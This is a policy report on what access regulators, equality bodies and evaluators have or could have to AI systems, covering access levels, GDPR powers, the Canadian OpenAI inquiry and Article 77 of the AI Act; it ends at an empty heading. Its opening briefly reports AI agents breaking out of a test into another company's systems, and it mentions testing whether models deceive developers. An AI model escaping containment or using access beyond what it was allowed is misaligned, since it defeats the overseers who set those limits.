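# Investigative access to AI systems: which bodies should have it and on what terms

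## Who investigates AI systems and what they can be given

Investigative access is what an outside body may see, test or question to establish how an AI system behaves and why. The bodies that want it differ widely. An equality body may have a complaint from a job applicant whom a program rejected. A data protection authority may suspect that the same program misuses personal data, and a specialist firm may want to know whether the underlying language model would deceive its developers. In each case a company holds the evidence. Auditors ask for more access and companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. The dispute became urgent in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only outside inquiry consisted of three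 researchers at OpenAI's offices for six days.

### What there is to look at

When an employer uses a model to screen job applicants, it gives the model a job advertisement and a CV, and the model returns a verdict. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen language models on this task, instructing each to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview.

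A model like this is one long calculation that turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and predicts the next word. The weights are the fixed numbers in that calculation. The developer sets them through training, in which the model predicts text and an automatic procedure adjusts each weight slightly towards values that would have made the prediction better. The models that Gao and colleagues tested have between 8 billion and 397 billion weights.

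A model's weights are the same for every applicant, but its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before giving an answer, differ for each CV. Roughly, a layer takes in a list of numbers x and passes on h = f(Wx), where W is the layer's table of weights, f is a simple fixed function and h is the list of activations that goes to the next layer. Individual activations look meaningless, but patterns in them can carry meaning. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, averaged a model's activations over texts about White candidates, did the same for Black candidates, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and a CV's position along it roughly measures how the model represents the candidate's race. When they shifted that position (and a similar one for gender) to the midpoint between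 the groups, gaps in interview rates that had reached 12% typically fell below 1%.

The last layer gives a raw score, called a logit, to every word that could come next. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and their logarithms are the log-probabilities. Suppose that "yes" gets a probability of 0.95 for one applicant and 0.55 for another whose CV differs only in the name. Gao and colleagues ran their models at a setting that always picks the most likely word, so both applicants get the interview. The answers are identical, but the log-probabilities differ, at about −0.05 and −0.60. For this reason *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) treats seeing a decision, a score and a logit as three separate conditions for an auditor.

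Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text known as the chain of thought. This text is more output, which the model produces word by word just as it produces the answer, and not a record of the underlying calculation. Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for decisions that race or gender had demonstrably skewed.

Job applicants deal with an AI system, not a model alone. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, defines a system as a model built into an application with an interface, data feeds and safety filters. One company may have trained the model, another may have built the screening tool, and the employer may have written the tool's instructions. An investigator who gets everything from one of them can still lack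 something essential that another holds.

### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for access to AI systems come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adopts the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box, and adds a fourth category for everything outside the model.

An investigator with black-box access sends inputs to a system and reads its outputs. The hiring study by Gao and colleagues used only this kind of access, through commercial interfaces that anyone can pay to use. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles, identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively White name, and counted the answers. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured the White-coded names by 2.12 percentage points. Models released from 2024 on showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of the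 Black-coded names.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities or selected activations. It can also include fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples the investigator chooses. White-box access gives full access to the internals. Karvonen and Marks used it in their work on race directions, which was possible because anyone can download the weights of models such as Gemma and Mistral.

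Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, source code, logs, documents and people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists sources ranging from records of computing use to board minutes, organisation charts and casual conversations with employees. In the hiring case, this kind of access could decide the result. Karvonen and Marks started with models that looked fair in simple tests. Substantial gaps appeared when they added details that a real employer's instructions contain, such as a company name, a paragraph on company culture, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Without the employer's actual instructions, an investigator can run thousands of careful tests on what amounts to a different system.

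### One vocabulary, several meanings

Authors agree more on the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box than on what they cover. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, and Brundage and colleagues place a model's raw written reasoning at different levels, even though their papers came out in the same month and share two authors. Hurel and colleagues base their three levels on those of Charnock and colleagues but move raw reasoning up a level. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) differs most from the others. It is written for people reconstructing an incident, and its grey-box investigator is typically a firm that deploys someone else's model. That firm has the logs, the prompts and the record of what the system did, but cannot see inside the model.

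| | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues | Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw written reasoning | black-box | grey-box | grey-box | not classified |
| Logits | grey-box | grey-box | grey-box | not classified |
| Logs and system prompts | separate scale for information | grey-box (sampled logs) | grey-box (system prompts) | grey-box |
| Full training data | separate scale for information | white-box | white-box | white-box |

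Because of this disagreement, a contract that promises "grey-box access" could deliver logits without logs, or the reverse, and both sides could claim to have kept to it. Training data raises the same problem for white-box access, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes as typically excluding it.

In the rest of this report, black-box access means sending a model inputs and reading its outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning. Grey-box access means black-box access plus either some internals, such as log-probabilities or selected activations, or the ability to fine-tune the model through the company's interface. White-box access means the ability to run any computation on a model's full internals, with or without a copy of the weights. Documents, training data, logs, source code and staff always count as outside-the-box, whoever holds them.

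### Running a model and holding it

Much of the dispute between companies and auditors is over whether auditors should get a copy of a model's weights. For most purposes, the weights are the product. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters, alter it or pass it on, and nobody can recall it. These risks are much smaller if auditors run computations on weights that stay on the company's machines. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access and class it as a very light form of grey-box access. In their comparison of techniques, it allows everything that full white-box access does except copying the parameters.

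An investigator might send code through an interface and receive only the results, perhaps after developing the code on a mock version of the model. Or they might work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear plants. Information about the model could still leak under either arrangement. Casper and colleagues point out that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect a model. A small subset of weights probably reveals little, whereas some intermediate results could reveal a lot. For example, someone who learns an activation and its product with a weight can recover the weight by dividing the product by the activation.

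An investigator that tests a model on the company's machines has to trust the company to keep the tests private, to let them continue for as long as the investigator likes, and to leave the model unchanged, unless someone builds in a way to check. A regulator or laboratory with its own copy would not depend on the company for any of this. There is little experience to judge by so far. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself.

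### The bodies

Several public bodies deal with AI as part of older duties. Data protection authorities enforce the law on personal data, such as the data in CVs that a screening tool processes. Equality bodies enforce or promote anti-discrimination law. Ombudsmen are independent officials who investigate complaints, mainly about public administration, and can usually make recommendations but not binding orders. The Austrian government's *Artificial Intelligence* page on Digital Austria lists the fields in which public bodies have a role in protecting fundamental rights under the EU AI Act. These also include consumer and child protection, media supervision and elections.

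The AI Act also has its own regulators. National market surveillance authorities enforce it against AI systems on the market. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, which can be used for tasks as different as screening and programming.

Government institutes test advanced AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary agreements with developers. Private evaluators do similar testing under contract. METR measures how much substantial work an AI can do, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue their own aims, and Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. Academic researchers, such as the three finance scholars behind the hiring study, mostly have the same access as paying customers.

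### Compelled and granted access

Data protection authorities have compelled access, which rests on law and does not require the company's consent. Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) empowers an authority to audit a company, order it to provide any information the authority requires, obtain all personal data and necessary information, and enter premises to reach the data-processing equipment there. Compelled access can also be indirect. Under Article 77 of the EU's AI Act, as amended in 2026, bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documentation from the market surveillance authority when they need it for their mandates.

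Dehghantanha and Homayoun nevertheless use the outside regulator as their standard example of a black-box investigator, who sees a model's outputs and needs the model holder's cooperation for anything deeper. This understates regulators' legal powers, at least where the GDPR applies, though it may describe practice fairly. The powers in Article 58 cover information, personal data, premises and equipment, but do not explicitly include a right to run experiments on a model. An authority that obtains such material also needs people who can interpret it. Ireland's human rights and equality commission, IHREC, made a related point in a letter to its government about Article 77, asking for changes so that bodies like itself could "obtain, understand and use" the documents.

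Private evaluators have no such powers and depend on access granted under a contract or voluntary agreement. Brundage and colleagues describe the contracts as bespoke, with terms that the public rarely sees and with developers able to influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the code spells out duties that the AI Act imposes. Signatories commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", though the code does not specify how much is sufficient.

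Four questions therefore apply to every route: what triggers an investigation, what the investigator can demand, what it may publish, and what happens if the company refuses. The answers differ even among routes that are all called audits. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, opens investigations after complaints or press reports or on its own initiative, and plans its audits each year according to risk. A contracted evaluation starts when the company agrees to one. The evaluator can demand only what the contract lists, and the contract may include a redaction right, which lets the company remove material from the report before publication. The routes differ most in what happens after a refusal. A data protection authority can respond with an order and a fine, while an ombudsman can usually respond only with a critical report. If a company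 never agreed to an evaluation, the evaluator has no contract to enforce.

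## How data protection authorities investigate AI

Data protection authorities in the EU get their investigative powers mainly from Article 58(1) of the GDPR. It lists six powers, none of which mentions AI, so investigators have to work out how each one applies to a model.

### What Article 58 yields

An authority learns little about a model from two of the six listed powers: reviewing the data protection certificates a company holds and notifying the company of an alleged infringement. It can use the other four to gather evidence.

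An authority can order a company to provide any information it requires for its work. An AI developer could be ordered to explain where its training data came from, or to hand over the results of internal tests or the instructions that an employer wrote for a screening tool. Such orders are easy to issue, but the company writes the answers, and an authority with nothing to check them against has to rely on the company's description of the model. The wording of the power also covers only providing information, so an authority may not be able to make a company create it, for example by running 10,000 pairs of CVs through its tool and reporting the results.

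The power to carry out data protection audits lets an authority examine a whole operation, including procedures that were left out of written correspondence. Auditors of a recruitment tool can ask which details of a CV it uses, whether anyone has measured its accuracy and how long the provider keeps rejected applications. The law does not specify how far they may examine the software itself.

An authority can also obtain access to all personal data and all information necessary for its tasks. For a screening tool, that includes the CVs, the scores and the logs that connect them, which may be enough to compare outcomes between groups of applicants without examining the model. For a language model, it includes personal data in the training set and in users' conversations. It also includes the model's weights if they contain personal data or are necessary for the authority's tasks.

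Finally, an authority can enter premises and access the data-processing equipment there, subject to EU and national procedural law. This power is most useful when an organisation keeps its own servers in the authority's country. A large model usually runs in data centres, often on another continent, so inspectors visiting a local sales office may find only laptops.

### When a model contains personal data

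These powers serve data protection law, so authorities can use them only where there is a link to personal data. A CV-screening tool clearly has that link, because every CV is personal data. A model on its own is harder to classify. Its weights are numbers and contain no names, so a developer can argue that no personal data remains after training.

In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues opinions to help national authorities apply the GDPR consistently, whether AI models trained on personal data are anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that they are not always anonymous. For example, a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice is clearly not anonymous. In other models, information about people may remain "absorbed" in the weights even though nobody meant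 to put it there.

A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. The authority has to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data, given the cost, time and technology available. A model that anyone can download therefore needs stronger protection than one that only employees can reach.

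The two conditions call for different kinds of access. Black-box access is enough to test for leaks through queries. Direct extraction works on the model itself with little or no use of the query interface, so testing for it properly requires something close to white-box access. A chatbot that declines every question about private individuals could still fail the test because, as the EDPB notes, measures applied to a model's outputs may lower the risk from queries without affecting the risk of direct extraction.

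Several kinds of attack can serve as tests. In a regurgitation test, the tester tries to make the model repeat passages from its training data. In model inversion and reconstruction, the tester tries to recover training records from the model. In attribute inference, the tester tries to deduce an unknown fact about a person, and in membership inference, the tester tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership inference often relies on log-probabilities. If a model gives an unusually high probability to a sentence about a named woman's diagnosis, and a much lower one to the same sentence with another diagnosis, the original may have been in its training data.

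It may also have guessed correctly. Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr argue in a 2024 paper, cited by the EDPB, that membership inference cannot prove that a model was trained on someone's data. Measuring how often the attack gives a false alarm would require a version of the model trained without the record, and nobody retrains a large model for that purpose. Failed attacks are evidence only that the model resists those particular attacks.

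The EDPB does not expect authorities to run all these tests themselves. It asks them to judge the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of the tests that the company has run, and to review its documents. Ideally the file contains:

- the data protection impact assessment, or the decision that none was necessary, and any advice from the company's data protection officer
- the measures taken for each source of training data, with the relevant web addresses, and the threats they were meant to counter
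- the ratio of training data to parameters, with an analysis of its effect on the model
- reports on who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results
- what the developer told the companies that deploy the model about the remaining risks.

This approach relies heavily on the company's own testing, but it also puts the burden of proof on the company. If an authority cannot confirm from the company's records that the measures were effective, it can find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

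An authority has less power over a model that passes the anonymity test. The EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to the model's later operation if no personal data are involved, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. If users then enter personal data, the GDPR applies, but only to the processing of those data. An authority can therefore investigate how almost any hiring system processes a CV, but it would have a much weaker basis for investigating whether the same model deceives its developers in a laboratory exercise with invented people.

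### What investigators have seen

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited companies whose AI tools find, screen and select job candidates. The companies took part voluntarily, in what *AI tools in recruitment* (ICO, 2024) calls "consensual audit engagements". The audits ran from August 2023 to May 2024 and produced 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes, according to the law firm Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools*. The companies accepted every recommendation at least in part (ICO, 2024).

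Some of the findings bear directly on discrimination. Some tools inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, according to the law firm BCLP's *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024), and some let recruiters filter out people with protected characteristics. Auditors also found that some providers had not tested accuracy properly. Findings like these can come from documents, interviews and demonstrations, so they do not establish that the ICO ran the tools on its own test candidates. The audits also excluded generative AI, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools*, so they did not cover language models like those in the hiring study by Gao and colleagues.

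The Dutch authority's case on childcare benefits also concerned a system's inputs. In 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its use of applicants' nationality, including as an indicator in a model that selected applications for checks. To establish a violation of this kind, an authority needs records showing that the model received nationality as an input, but it does not need to examine the model's inner workings.

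Italy's authority, the Garante, investigated a language model directly. In March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante issued an emergency ban and then investigated, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* recounts. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

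*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, lists the charges against OpenAI. The company had allegedly failed to report the breach, trained its models without a legal basis, informed people poorly, not checked users' ages and not carried out an earlier order to run a campaign. These charges all concern the company's conduct, so an authority could establish them from documents, the company's answers and the publicly available service, without testing what the weights contained.

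The Court of Rome suspended the order in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it a year later without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the breach occurred, but it set up an Irish subsidiary four days later, and the Irish authority formally recognised the subsidiary as the company's establishment in February 2024.

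The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date, and it passed only the continuing ones to Ireland. The court held that an open case moves to the lead authority once a company has a recognised establishment, whatever the kind of violation. There are exceptions for urgent measures and purely local matters, but the court found that none applied. Other European authorities had already handed their files to Ireland. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the charges, and describes a company's choice of country as "a strategic lever for risk management". A company can thus change which authority investigates it during a case, if it acts before the final decision.

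### The Canadian inquiry into OpenAI

A Canadian investigation of OpenAI shows most clearly what an authority can learn without access to a model's internals. The federal privacy regulator and its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta conducted it jointly, each under its own laws. It began with a complaint in April 2023 and ended with the publication of OIPC Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* in May 2026.

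The regulators asked to access and examine OpenAI's systems. The company refused, citing security, confidentiality and operational considerations, but it supplied extensive written submissions through its lawyers, including results of its own evaluations of its privacy measures. Investigators also interviewed several employees, some at the company's San Francisco headquarters. Between November 2023 and May 2024, a team in the federal regulator's laboratory tested ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as an ordinary user would. The team created accounts, looked at how often the service warned about inaccuracy, tried the data export tool and checked whom the service treated as a public figure.

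The regulators had outside-the-box access to people and documents and black-box access to the product, which was enough to settle some questions. OpenAI acknowledged that it collected, used and disclosed personal information, and the regulators treated this as evidence. OpenAI also argued that Canadian law did not apply to its work before ChatGPT's launch in Canada. The regulators rejected this argument, partly because OpenAI conceded that it had developed the product with personal information from Canada.

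They had to infer what the training data contained. Because OpenAI had few privacy protections when it collected the data, they concluded that the datasets "necessarily included" significant amounts of personal information, including medical details and information about children. The inference is convincing, and it supported their finding that the initial collection was overbroad and therefore unlawful. But it doesn't establish how much medical information there was, whose it was or whether the finished models could reproduce it. An investigator with access could have searched the data and run the extraction tests the EDPB describes.

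OpenAI also told the regulators about a newer tool that detects and masks identifying details of private individuals in its training data. The company had applied its new measures only to later models. The regulators considered whether the measures were adequate but did not test any of the newer models, which by then included GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. After three years, they had findings about two old models and the company's account of what it had done since. The provincial regulators can issue orders, but the federal regulator can only make recommendations.

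### Trade secrets

Confidentiality, one of OpenAI's grounds for refusing, is a weaker argument in the EU when a dispute concerns an automated decision about a person. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union heard the case of CK, an Austrian woman. A mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk.

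The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling CK more. It lost in 2019 and still provided nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again. The information she had received appeared wrong because it showed her with very good credit.

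The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the company would have to disclose. The expert said the company should disclose the personal data it had used, the formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The expert said it should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

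The CJEU, however, held that CK had a right to learn, in clear language, which of her data the company had used and how they led to the result. The company could not satisfy that right by simply handing over a complex formula, and complexity did not excuse it from explaining. Telling her how much different personal data would have changed the outcome might be acceptable. This method resembles the paired test from the hiring study, applied to one person.

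If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person requesting access may see. The judges also found that the GDPR rules out provisions like Austria's, which as a rule denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. This works partly because the GDPR binds the staff of data protection authorities to professional secrecy.

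An authority can therefore see evidence that the person affected cannot. But the ruling concerns explanations of automated decisions that significantly affect individuals, and it does not create a general right to inspect models. Like the Vienna court, the authority must still find a way to tell whether the company's account is true. An expert can check a credit score formula by running other people's data through it and comparing the results with their recorded scores. A language model has no short formula to check. The nearest equivalent would be to rerun past decisions on the same version of the model with the same instructions, which is possible only if the company has kept both.

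### Britain's new powers

In February 2026 the ICO opened formal investigations into X Internet Unlimited Company and X.AI over the chatbot Grok. ICO (2026) explained that it acted because of reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including children, without their consent. Two days after opening the investigations, the regulator gained two new powers under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

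The UK's data protection regulator already has strong investigative powers. Under *Data Protection Act 2018, Section 146* (2018), it can serve an "assessment notice" that requires a company to let inspectors enter premises, examine and copy documents, examine equipment, and watch personal data being processed. The company must also explain what the inspectors find. In principle, inspectors could stand beside an engineer while a screening tool processes real CVs. The notice can also require the company to make staff available for interview, but only those who are willing.

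The regulator's new power to issue interview notices removes that last restriction. A notice obliges a person to attend and answer questions, as the law firm Kingsley Napley explains. Interviewing an engineer who knows why a model behaves as it does may help an investigation more than a large set of documents would.

The other power lets the regulator order a company to commission a report on a specified matter from an outside expert, called an "approved person". *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the 2025 Act sets out the procedure, which later proposals for choosing auditors can use as a model. The company nominates someone, and the regulator approves the nominee if satisfied that the person is suitable. If it is not satisfied, or if the company misses the deadline, the regulator chooses the expert itself. The company pays in either case. It must give the expert all the assistance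 they reasonably require or face a penalty.

These provisions do not limit the report to documents. The regulator could plausibly name a specialist in testing language models to establish whether a model reproduces personal data from its training set. The specialist could then argue that running computations on the model's internals, on the company's own machines, is assistance they reasonably require. That would come close to compelled white-box access, though the matter would still have to concern compliance with data protection law. In June 2026, the ICO said in *One year on* that it would use the new powers "where necessary for the most serious cases". It had yet to issue final guidance on the procedure.

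A company can also delay an investigation by appealing against an assessment notice, because it normally need not comply until the appeal is over. If the regulator explains why the matter is urgent, the wait can be cut to seven days. It can be shorter if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a violation and the notice does not cover a home. A company can update a model even within a week, so an expert sent to find out why a system produced a harmful result may need the version that was running at the time, along with its logs.

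## How equality bodies get evidence of algorithmic discrimination

Data protection law can help a rejected job applicant find out how a company used her own data. To show discrimination, she also needs to know how the company's hiring software treated other applicants, and the company usually holds those records.

EU law prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. A screening tool that deducts points from women does this. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A tool that deducts points for career breaks may discriminate indirectly, because more women than men take them.

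An equality body can pursue either kind by demanding the evidence from the company, or by collecting enough evidence from outside to make the company prove that it did not discriminate.

### Powers to request information

Equality bodies' powers to demand evidence vary by country. France's Defender of Rights, an ombudsman that is also an equality body, can require documents, summon people for questioning and inspect premises under a 2011 law, and obstructing it is a crime. When the EU adopted common standards for equality bodies in 2024, Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency could ask a company for a statement if the complainant agreed, but could not compel an answer.

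The European Union set those standards in two directives, 2024/1499 and 2024/1500, which together cover discrimination on grounds such as race, religion, disability, age, sexual orientation and sex. Article 8 of the first requires states to empower equality bodies to conduct inquiries and to give them "effective rights to access information and documents" needed to establish whether discrimination has occurred. The article does not mention testing, and it sets no deadline for answering or penalty for refusing. A state may also assign inquiries to a different body, which must then give the equality body its results on request. AI appears only in the preamble, which calls for staff and technology that would let equality bodies assess automated systems.

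States had until 19 June 2026 to put the directives into national law. In July, the Commission opened infringement procedures against the 22 of 27 that had not reported doing so completely (European Commission, *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*). The 22 include Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Finland, but also France, so being on the list does not mean that a country's equality body is weak. Most infringement cases end before they reach the Court of Justice, according to *The EU takes legal action against Member States*, a summary by the disability rights network ENIL.

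Even a strong power to request documents is of little use to an equality body that does not know a system exists. *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025) points out that public administrations often do not report which systems they use, so investigators do not know where to start. Finnish administrations must publish this information on their websites, but systematic databases remain underdeveloped. Freedom of information requests are a poor substitute. When French campaigners asked about the model that scores family benefit recipients for risk, the agency released only the source code for former versions and a partly blacked-out list of variables.

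### Making the company prove its case

If a complainant in an EU discrimination case establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the company must prove that it did not breach the principle of equal treatment. This rule, known as the shifted burden of proof, appears in the EU's directives on racial equality, on employment, and on equal access to goods and services for women and men.

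Suppose a screening tool selects 300 of 1,000 men for interview but only 180 of 1,000 women with similar qualifications. A court could presume discrimination from these figures even if nobody outside the company knew the reason for the gap. The employer would then have to show either that the gap had nothing to do with sex or that the criterion behind it was justified. An employer that does not understand its own tool, or will not explain it, can do neither. The complainant therefore needs evidence only of the tool's results, which she might get from records or black-box tests.

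The Court of Justice applied this reasoning to an opaque pay system in the 1989 *Danfoss* case. A Danish employer paid individual supplements, and its staff could not tell how it calculated them. Their union showed that women's average pay was 6.85% lower than men's. The court held that where a pay system totally lacks transparency and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate.

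Galina Meister applied twice for the same job at a German company, which rejected her both times without an interview. She asked to see the file of the person it had hired. In 2012 the court held that she had no right to this information, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts from which to presume discrimination. A company therefore does not automatically lose by refusing, but its refusal can strengthen a case that already has some support, such as strong qualifications or a suspicious pattern in the results.

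A single applicant can rarely find those first facts. The European Union expects equality bodies to do so, and the preamble to Directive 2024/1499 links their inquiries to the burden of proof. It also cites the court's 2008 *Feryn* judgment, which confirmed that discrimination can exist without an identified victim. A Belgian equality body had brought that case in its own name. The judgment matters for algorithms because people generally do not know about the job adverts or offers that a system never showed them. However, the older directives still let states exempt proceedings from the shifted burden of proof if the court or another competent body investigates the facts itself.

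### What investigators saw in four cases

In March 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled on the case of a man who had been refused credit for an online purchase by a lender's automated system. The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman had investigated and taken the case to the tribunal. The system awarded points for sex, age, first language and place of residence, using statistics on how often people in each group failed to pay. The man lost points for being male and for having Finnish rather than Swedish as his first language. He would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

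The tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds, prohibited the practice and backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000. The investigators knew which characteristics affected the score and whether each raised or lowered it, which for a simple points system is close to seeing the whole model. The tribunal did not need statistics on other applicants because the protected characteristics were themselves inputs.

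During the pandemic, Robin Pocornie, a Black student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, took exams at home using Proctorio, monitoring software that has to detect the student's face through a webcam. She reported that it repeatedly failed to detect hers and that she had to shine a lamp on her face to continue. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, presumed discrimination based on her account and on research showing that face detection often works less well on darker skin. It gave the university ten weeks to prove otherwise.

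The university responded with an analysis of log data that compared her exam sessions with those of other students. In October 2023 the Institute concluded that the software had not put her at a disadvantage because of her skin colour, though it criticised how the university had handled her complaint. Shifting the burden of proof had produced evidence that she could not have obtained herself. But the university selected and analysed that evidence, and the Institute reached its conclusion without testing the face detection model. The logs could show whether she had more trouble than other students in these exams, but not how well the software detects dark-skinned faces in general.

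Neither of the two cases about Facebook required anyone to complain of personal harm. Global Witness, a campaign group, bought adverts for real vacancies in several countries and asked Facebook to show them to adults there, without specifying their sex. Meta's statistics for advertisers then showed that adverts for mechanics had gone overwhelmingly to men and adverts for preschool teachers mostly to women. Any advertiser could have run this test, because it needed only black-box access, a modest budget and Meta's breakdown of results by sex.

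In February 2025 the Dutch Institute ruled on a complaint that Global Witness helped prepare. It found that Meta had discriminated indirectly on grounds of sex when showing job adverts to Facebook users in the Netherlands. The Institute considered the figures sufficient for a presumption of discrimination, which Meta did not rebut. The French Defender of Rights reached the same conclusion in October 2025, after complaints by Global Witness and two women's organisations, and recommended that Meta change its system.

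Both bodies found discrimination without relying on an inspection of the model that decides who sees an advert. Their lack of access matters more for the remedy. A Finnish lender can delete sex from its points table, and an inspector can check that it has done so. But Meta's model may infer what men and women tend to click on from hundreds of details, so removing sex as an input might change little. A body that has never seen the model cannot recommend a specific repair, though it can repeat the adverts and see whether the gap has narrowed. Both bodies' decisions were also non-binding, unlike the Finnish one.

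### Article 77 of the AI Act

The AI Act gives equality bodies another way to learn how a system works internally. It requires companies to keep files on "high-risk" AI, which includes the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. *Article 77* gives bodies that protect fundamental rights a right to those files. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, rewrote the article. The new version took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's general starting date, so the original right to documents probably never applied in practice.

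| | Original text (2024) | Amended text (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the request goes | No addressee named; the body informs the market surveillance authority | The market surveillance authority |
| What the body can get | Documentation | Information or documentation |
| Which systems | High-risk uses listed in Annex III | No such limit |
| Format | Accessible language and format | Accessible language, machine-readable, sent electronically |
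| The authority's duty | None at this stage | Grant access without undue delay, asking the provider or deployer where necessary |
| Technical testing | High-risk systems, on a reasoned request | Unchanged |

Under either version, an equality body can get material only if its state has put it on a public list and it needs the material for its legal mandate. Ireland listed nine bodies. Under the original text, an equality body investigating a recruitment tool could have asked for the material directly from the company that made the tool or the employer that used it, and told the market surveillance authority about the request. Under the amended text, it asks the authority, which hands over what it has and asks the company or the employer for the rest.

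Not all lawyers read the original that way. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024), a guide for Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, already described the access right as a request to the market surveillance authority. The wording makes a direct right more plausible, because it requires a body to inform the authority of its request, which would make little sense if the body had sent the request to the authority.

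Once the body has the files, it can start by checking where the training and test data came from, as Mittelstadt advises, because gaps and old prejudices in the data carry over into the system. The files should also contain tests of bias, results for different groups and the company's reasons for treating a particular bias as acceptable. For some systems, they will include an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights and reports of incidents after launch. Most of this is the company's assessment of itself. A recruitment firm might report accuracy for women and for ethnic minorities but not for women from ethnic minorities, and the file would then look complete while leaving out the group with the worst results.

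If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has broken the law, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing, but it must give reasons. Mittelstadt suggests that these would include too narrow a range of fairness tests and documents that the body cannot understand. The authority must then arrange the test within a reasonable time and with the "close involvement" of the equality body. The article does not specify whether the testers get black-box access or more. Confidentiality rules apply to everything the equality body receives, and only the market surveillance authority can ask for source code, under strict conditions.

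If the results show that a system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days at most. Mittelstadt thinks this may be the strongest enforcement mechanism open to equality bodies, although they can only initiate it.

### The dispute over the detour

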